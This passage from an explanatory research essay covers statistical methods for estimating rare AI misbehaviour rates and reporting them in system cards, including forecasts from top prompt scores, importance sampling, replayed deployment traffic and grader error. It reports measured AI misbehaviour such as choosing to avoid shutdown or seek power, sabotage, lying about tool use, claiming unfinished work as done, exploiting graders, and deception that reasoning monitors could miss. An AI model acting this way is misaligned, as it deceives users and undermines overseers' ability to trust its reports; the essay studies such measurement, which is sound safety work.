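| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Sampling one response to each of the ten worst evaluation prompts would have only about a 0.3% chance of showing the behaviour, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. Among a million prompts, however, the worst one would produce the behaviour about once in 18 attempts, and the less extreme prompts would together produce more of it. If users sent each of the million prompts once, the worst 1% would produce about five instances of it on this line, so at least one would be almost certain.

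The forecast in this example also depends heavily on a few prompts. If the highest measured probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1% and the other nine were unchanged, the forecast for a million prompts would rise from 5.4% to about 13%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a variant of Claude write 100,000 prompts. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this probability exactly without sampling any responses.

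They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
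|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one event (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, an average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors are in tiny probabilities, where a huge ratio makes little practical difference. The average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The method did better with more data. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10.

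The line through the top ten underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is fairly reassuring, because an underestimate gives the developer false confidence, whereas an overestimate may delay a release unnecessarily.

Jones and colleagues' second set of tests is closer to the misbehaviour in system cards. They generated 100,000 system prompts that set up a model as an assistant in various fields with various personalities, then gave it two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For the worst system prompt, their method's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, or about 15%, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 0.19 for their method and 0.28 for the baseline when no evaluation prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. On measures that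 combined ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line holds that far.

### The cost of measuring elicitation probabilities

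Calculating a sentence's probability directly works only when the evaluator can specify the harmful output in advance. An agent can sabotage a task in too many ways to list, so the evaluator has to estimate the elicitation probability from repeated runs.

Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling with short responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million in total, and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were good, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten for the worst prompt, or a factor of about 1.5. But even a smaller study of an agent, with 1,000 scenarios and 100 runs of each, would need 100,000 runs, many of which might last hours.

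Repeated sampling can also miss very low probabilities. A scenario with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will show no events in 100 runs about 90% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, for which no score can be calculated. For substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any events, Jones and colleagues increased the number of responses to 500 per prompt. They suggest reducing the number of responses needed by dropping prompts that clearly will not reach the top ten.

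### A later test on real prompts

The first independent test was much less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The test covered eleven openly available models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all of them.

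One illustrated forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst of another 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60. This example was picked to show a large error, but it forecast for only about eight times as many prompts as were in the evaluation set.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. The second is that the evaluation set contains every kind of prompt that will matter in use. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A million evaluation prompts would probably include none, but ten billion uses would include about 100. The top ten scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and a forecast based on them would not account for the dangerous kind.

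This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, so a small sample was likely to resemble the rest. Real users send a much wider mixture of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that chance tends to raise forecasts based on the top ten scores, which fits the mostly high forecasts in the original tests. On real prompts, other errors outweighed this upward bias.

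Their solution is to fine-tune the model, rather than change the forecast, so that its highest scores lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But they trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk. For now, a high forecast from the top ten prompts is a useful warning, but a low one is good evidence of safety only if the evaluation prompts closely match real use.

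### Making rare outputs common

Another approach is importance sampling, which samples where failures are more frequent and then corrects the result. Engineers have long used it to study rare failures. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response 0.01% of the time, and an altered version gives it 20% of the time. Each such response from the altered version counts as 0.01/20, or 0.0005 of an event. In 500 samples, the altered version would produce about 100 of these responses, which add up to 0.05 events. Dividing by 500 recovers the original rate of 0.01%. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that they contained none of these responses.

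*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which predates the forecasts from top scores, compared importance sampling with a method based on a model's internal workings. It estimated how often inputs from a precisely defined pool would make a small language model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word). Its version of importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare token, then corrects for how strongly the search favoured them. The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the scores that the model computes for each possible token, and uses it to calculate how often the rare token would score highest, even if it never did in the sample.

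Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The follow-up *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same setting for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It also identifies a weakness in one form of activation extrapolation, which splits each input's internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs provide a million combinations, but the estimate is biased if the two parts depend on each other. The method removes any correlation between them, but they can still be dependent.

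In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole responses from models with up to about 14 billion parameters, which is closer to the misconduct that system cards report than a single token from a small model. They first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave their most likely response. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%.

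To reduce the sampling needed, Angell and colleagues created unsafe versions of the models by adding a vector to their internal activations. The corrected estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, harmless rewording of a request could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones. They also report that extreme value theory, applied to these estimates, accurately predicted the average and worst-case harm on new requests. This supports the general idea behind the forecasts from top scores, though the evidence comes from a benchmark instead of real traffic.

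The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the altered version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low. The evaluator also needs the probabilities that both models assign to each response, which outside evaluators often can't get.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An evaluator might send a set of prompts, keep the 10% with the most extreme responses, generate variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If this takes three rounds and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

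Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a behaviour that varies by degree, so it suits response length better than sabotage. The prompts were also strings of tokens generated by a mathematical formula, so they describe the results as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

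### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to measure low rates in ordinary use is to take a very large sample of that use. One example is Astra's 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, in which the model wrote a new final turn for earlier conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the same approach on ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations with four models. OpenAI graded both the simulated replies and, after release, the real ones.

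The sample sizes determine the upper bound on any behaviour that never appears, assuming independent trials and a perfect grader.

| Sample | Size | Upper bound with no events, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Codex tasks for Astra | 54,218 | 5.5 |
| Replayed WildChat conversations, for each model | 100,000 | 3.0 |
| Codex runs used to simulate GPT-5.5 | about 120,000 | 2.5 |
| Real traffic of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, each | about 200,000 | 1.5 |
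| Real traffic of GPT-5.4 | about 700,000 | 0.43 |

The bound for GPT-5.4 is about one in 230,000 conversations, far lower than any test with a few hundred trials could give. OpenAI's own detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour was nearly seven times as high, at 2.86 per 100,000. OpenAI assumed that an automated audit would detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. Each behaviour then has to occur about 20 times on average to keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000.

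Even this much traffic is unlikely to include the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit for its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. It suggests that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, which would combine replayed traffic with importance sampling.

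The bounds also apply only to the traffic OpenAI sampled. The ChatGPT samples exclude business customers, API use, conversations with attachments and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week during a single model's release, often by more than they changed between models. An interval that treats two weeks of conversations as independent draws from a whole year's use would therefore be too narrow.

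### Whether the forecasts matched real use

OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. The next table compares some of the forecasts with the rates after release and with the previous model's rates. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
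| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Chance can't explain the error, because even 100,000 simulated replies would contain about 35 cases at the real rate. OpenAI attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. It estimates that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had been perfectly realistic.

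Across all the models it studied, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which is very good for such rare behaviours. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. Developers most need to know about large changes before release, and the simulation was more useful for predicting those. It beat the assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

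OpenAI registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The revised forecasts are weaker evidence than forecasts made entirely in advance, but much stronger than an explanation made after seeing the results.

Outside researchers can use a version of the method without private data. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when it used OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat conversations are ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024, so they are of little use for estimating how agents behave.

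### When grader errors outnumber events

At these rates, tiny grading errors can determine the result. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would produce 5 false alarms per 100,000, more than the rate of 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm. The grader must have done better than that, because it flagged only 3.7 per 100,000, but we can't tell from the count how many of those flags were correct. If the rate comes from all 700,000 conversations, it represents about 26 flags, few enough for people to check. Checking for missed events would take far more work. To put an upper bound of 3 per 100,000 on them, people would have to read 100,000 unflagged replies and find no problems.

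Many forecasts closely matched the rates measured after release, but this doesn't show that the rates are accurate, because OpenAI used the same graders for both. If a grader misses half of all deception both times, the forecast can match perfectly while both figures are half the true rate. Several of the graders also look for signs of deceptive intent in the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that these graders could miss deception if future models reason less openly.

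Repeated sampling has the same weakness. If a judge marked one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, then after 10,000 responses to each request, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm even if the model had never complied. An error rate that high could explain most of the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama. But they found only 17.9% for another model, Olmo-3-7B, with the same judge, so the judge's false-alarm rate on that model can't have been much above one in 50,000. If the rate was similar for Llama, most of Llama's failures were real.

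## Whether to report an interval, and what to report with it

System cards rarely give confidence intervals for misbehaviour rates. There are reasonable arguments for leaving them out, but each applies to only some of the results in a card.

### What an interval adds

As Kaur points out, intervals take little work to calculate because the developer already has the counts. It also has the results for each scenario, which it needs to allow for correlated trials. Only the correction for grader errors needs new work, because people have to label some of the trials.

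An interval also distinguishes zero cases in 100 trials, where the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is about 3%, from zero cases in 10,000 trials, where it is about 0.03%.

Some claims also look much weaker when reported with an interval. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight AI agents that operate a smartphone. They compared each agent's general phone skill with how often it chose safely when it took a relevant action at a risky moment. The correlation was only 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1. With eight agents, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so the data are consistent with a strong positive relationship, a fairly strong negative one, or none.

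The study shows that skill doesn't guarantee safety. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B had the same skill score, but when they took a relevant action, Kimi 2.5 chose safely 60% of the time and MAI-UI 8B 38%. Eight agents are too few to establish that skill and safety are almost unrelated in phone agents generally, though a reader who saw only the correlation might conclude that.

### When the test set is fixed

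Tang and colleagues give no error bars for their main results. They argue that the percentages are exact measurements on a fixed set of cases, not estimates. Their test contains 700 moments from real phone use at which the agent's next action could be safe or unsafe. In one example, a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a screen that demands a paid subscription. Claude Opus 4.6 took the unsafe action in 54 (7.9%) of the 684 moments that the researchers could score automatically.

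The 7.9% figure is an exact description of those 684 actions, so it needs no interval when used only to describe them. Similarly, the average height of a class of 30 pupils needs no interval if we only want to know about that class.

The result needs an interval when someone uses it to predict anything beyond what was measured. The same agent could act differently on the same screen in a second run. More importantly, the 684 screens represent a much larger number of risky moments on phones. The researchers chose the 700 moments from 736 validated candidates, which came mostly from 4,512 recorded sessions, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different rate.

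Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, took the unsafe action in 71 of the 684 moments (10.4%). Claude took it less often in these moments, but Gemini could be just as safe in similar ones, because the Newcombe interval for Gemini's rate minus Claude's runs from −0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. A paired test might settle the question, but it would need the results for each moment.

Tang and colleagues partly allow for this by basing their conclusions on patterns across several analyses rather than on small gaps between neighbouring models. They also give confidence intervals for the agreement between two human experts, which was measured on a sample of the agents' outputs. Their argument against error bars works for claims that are only about the test set. The claims in a system card are rarely that narrow, because its readers want to know how the model will behave after release.

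### When other errors may be larger

A better objection to reporting an interval is that, even if the trials are a sample, chance is a smaller source of error than the test itself. The scenarios may be unrealistic, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and the grader may apply an odd definition of deception. A narrow interval could then make a doubtful rate look precise.

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. ASSERT is a Microsoft tool that turns a written description of a behaviour into a test, runs the test and grades the results. The paper uses the tool to measure deception by GPT-5.5 in 120 conversations, with five scenarios for each combination of six kinds of deception and four kinds of situation. Grok 4.3 played the user and GPT-5.5 did the grading. The paper then changes one part of the test at a time. It reports the share of conversations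 that complied with the rules, which the next table converts into the share that failed.

| Change to the test | Conversations that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Grading the same conversations again, five times | 17% to 19% |
| Running the same scenarios again, three times | 13% to 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 as the grader | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 as the simulated user | Below 10% |
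| Grader flags any plausible evidence | About 20% |
| Grader flags only unambiguous evidence | Below 10% |

Changing the grader from Claude to Grok lowered the failure rate by 15 percentage points on the same conversations. Graders with similar totals also disagreed about individual cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude flagged 36 conversations between them, but both flagged only 10 of those.

The choice of grader changed which model had the lowest measured failure rate. The next table shows the failure rates for three models, each graded by all three.

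| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.7 as grader | Grok 4.3 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the grader, and Claude ranked first with the other two graders. Fogliato and colleagues therefore advise against treating a gap between models as decisive if reasonable changes to the test would shift the rates by more than the gap.

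The failure rate also depends on the number of grading criteria, because a conversation in this test failed if it broke any one of up to ten. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of conversations on each of ten criteria, and these errors were independent, it would fail about 10% of the conversations that broke none of them. Splitting one criterion into two could raise the failure rate without any change in the model.

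These results show that an interval is incomplete, but readers still need one to judge how much chance matters, which depends on the sample size. The 95% Wilson interval around the original 18% runs from about 12% to 26%. That width of 14 points is almost as large as the effect of changing the grader. With 12,000 conversations, the interval would be only about 1.4 points wide, while the graders would presumably disagree as much as before.

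Fogliato and colleagues do print Wilson intervals, and they list what those intervals leave out:

- errors by the grader
- choices about how to define and score the criteria
- similarities between cases that come from the same template
- whether the generated cases covered the situations they were meant to cover
- behaviour in any setting outside the test

This addresses false precision better than dropping the interval does, because 18% on its own looks more precise than 12% to 26% and leaves out all the same things.

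### When a harmless result isn't a safe one

An interval would make one zero in the phone study look much better than it is. In 77 of the scored moments, the agent faced a deceptive screen, such as a pop-up with a misleading close button. AutoGLM 9B took no unsafe actions in these moments, which gives an upper bound of 3.8% on its unsafe-action rate, but it took no safe actions either. All 77 times, it tapped somewhere irrelevant or otherwise failed to do anything useful, so the test gave no evidence about what it would choose if it could use the screen properly.

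The same problem affects the rates across all 684 moments. AutoGLM was unsafe in 9.5% of them, not much more than Claude's 7.9%. But AutoGLM took a relevant action in only 195 moments, compared with 450 for Claude. Of those actions, 33% of AutoGLM's were unsafe, compared with 12% of Claude's.

Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from a subset of the test and ran five models on it. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the models could no longer see what to press. A developer can keep a low rate like this from misleading readers by reporting how many trials gave the model a real opportunity to misbehave, and the rate among those trials.

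Test prompts can also differ from what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Finding no misbehaviour on such prompts puts no upper limit on the rate in real use unless the developer can justify a link between test results and real use. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts may still be close to what attackers send.

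### When one case is enough

Some findings are meant to show that a model can do something, not how often it does it. Suppose testers try a hundred ways of getting a model to sabotage a task, learning from each failure, and the last one works. They have established that the model can sabotage the task, but a rate of 1 in 100 means very little, because the attempts weren't independent and the testers stopped when they succeeded.

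Kaur shows why a single confirmed case is strong evidence that a model is capable of a behaviour. If the testers' procedure would produce a false finding only 1% of the time, a reproduced finding can multiply the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. For a rare behaviour, finding nothing barely changes those odds. The transcript and an account of how the testers obtained it are therefore more useful here than an interval. In AISI's July incident, the attempt to get malicious code into a public project would have been equally serious whether it happened in one run out of 122 or one out of 10,000.

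This argument doesn't cover most of the rates in system cards, because a developer that publishes a percentage, or writes that one model misbehaves half as often as another, is making a claim about frequency. It also doesn't cover reports that testers found nothing, since the value of such reports depends on how well the testers searched.

For a search by expert testers, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model already known to have the capability. The testers run the same procedure on that model and report how often they find the capability. If they find it in nine campaigns out of ten, failing to find it in the new model is some evidence that the new model lacks it, but if they find it in only one out of ten, that evidence is very weak. Even a good result on the control could mislead if the new model is better at recognising tests.

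### What outside reviewers have questioned

An interval applies to one rate. Developers combine many rates with other evidence to judge overall risk, and outside reviewers examine whether the evidence supports that judgement.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would improve some parts.

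METR was more critical of another Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's report doesn't adequately support this claim.

That is different from concluding that the risk is high. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises a METR review of Anthropic's risk report as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. Apollo Research was less willing to draw a conclusion from the low rates in its own tests of Astra.

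One rate in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 is limited more by how it was measured than by sample size. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations in a sample of episodes, and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of them and was adapting to exploit the grader in about 0.5%. The internal measurements are preliminary, and Anthropic considers some of the cases benign. But if the true figure is near 0.5%, counting more episodes by their written reasoning would narrow the interval without correcting the underestimate.

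Anthropic also relied heavily on related models to check Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised the training transcripts for review, and a version of Opus 4.7 was one of the two models that ran the automated behavioural audit. If both generations fail to recognise the same misbehaviour, a larger audit would miss it too. The ASSERT results suggest a fairly easy check, having a model from another developer grade some of the same transcripts.

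A problem is statistical if a larger or better designed sample would reduce it. It is a validity problem if the test measures something other than what the claim is about, which running more trials would not fix.

| Problem | Type | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Statistical | More trials |
| Many runs of a few scenarios | Statistical | More scenarios |
| Reporting the best of many comparisons | Statistical | Naming the main comparison beforehand |
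| Grader with known error rates | Mostly statistical | Correcting the rate, with more human labels |
| Graders that define the behaviour differently | Validity | Clearer criteria and a second grader |
| Agent unable to do anything relevant | Validity | Counting those trials separately |
| Model that recognises the test | Validity | More realistic scenarios |
| Prompts unlike real use | Validity | Prompts drawn from real use |

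### What to publish with a rate

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a test that found no harmful behaviour. The fields include the counts, two upper bounds (one of them adjusted for correlated trials), the success rate on a positive control, and how consistently the model behaves when testers reword the prompts. Kaur writes that developers already have all the data the template requires. That is true of the counts, but many developers would have to run new tests to measure the success rate on a positive control or the effect of rewording.

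A shorter list would still give readers most of what they need:

1. **Unit.** Define what counts as one trial and what counts as an event, including any severity threshold.
2. **Counts.** Give n and k as whole numbers in that same unit.
3. **Scenarios.** Give the number of scenarios, the samples per scenario, and how many scenarios produced at least one event.
4. **Interval.** Name the method and the confidence level, and state whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided.
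5. **Dependence.** Give the intra-cluster correlation and its source, or show the bound for several values. Kaur recommends printing the ordinary exact interval as well.
6. **Grader.** Identify the grader and give its sensitivity, its specificity and the number of human labels behind them.
7. **Rounding.** Print enough digits to recover k, and never print 0% if there was an event.
8. **Settings.** Give the model version, the instructions, the reasoning setting and any safeguards that were switched off.
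9. **Claim.** State which conclusion the result supports, and for which kinds of use.

Kaur's template helps developers decide what to claim by matching each sample size to the strongest conclusion it allows. After a clean result on 520 prompts, a developer concerned about a rate of 1% can claim that the result shifts the odds at least tenfold in favour of a rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. If the rate of concern is one in 10,000, the developer can claim only the upper bound of one in 174. For behaviours too rare for any practical test, the template calls for developers to name the other evidence they are relying on.

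Results are hard to check without the test settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the source left out at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format or how random the model's output was set to be. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one organisation had reported results. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell why such scores differ, even if each has an interval.

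Readers also need to know who ran the test and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this. It covers who the auditors are, how they were chosen and paid, what access and resources they had, the scope and method of the test, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations for each item.

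Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered these points, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on the scope of the test (1.25) and the method (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure disclosure, so a poor test could score well if its report was thorough. Access matters for a misbehaviour rate because an evaluator who has only a few days, or can't see the model's reasoning, may miss events.

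In a 2025 survey, Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, and developers' own safety policies. Most lacked guidance on how to report evaluations rigorously. The survey doesn't cover anything that governments or developers have issued since.

### Rewriting a claim of zero

A card might state that "the model did not sabotage any tasks". Suppose the developer ran 60 scenarios five times each and the grader flagged nothing. Suppose also that the same grader had caught 90 of 100 known cases of sabotage, and that results from an older model suggested an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2. The developer could then write:

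> The grader flagged no sabotage in 300 agent runs (60 scenarios, five runs each). The 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate in scenarios of this kind is therefore about 1.6%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same scenario and a grader that catches 90% of sabotage.

If the 300 runs were independent and the grader were perfect, the upper bound would be 1.0% rather than 1.6%. Allowing for correlation between runs with the beta-binomial model raises it to 1.4%, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives 1.6%. The sensitivity is uncertain because it was estimated from only 100 cases, but a value of 0.84 would raise the bound only to 1.7%.

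The correlation matters more. If the developer had no older results to use, it could assume the worst case, in which each scenario counts as only one independent trial. This would raise the bound to 5.4%.
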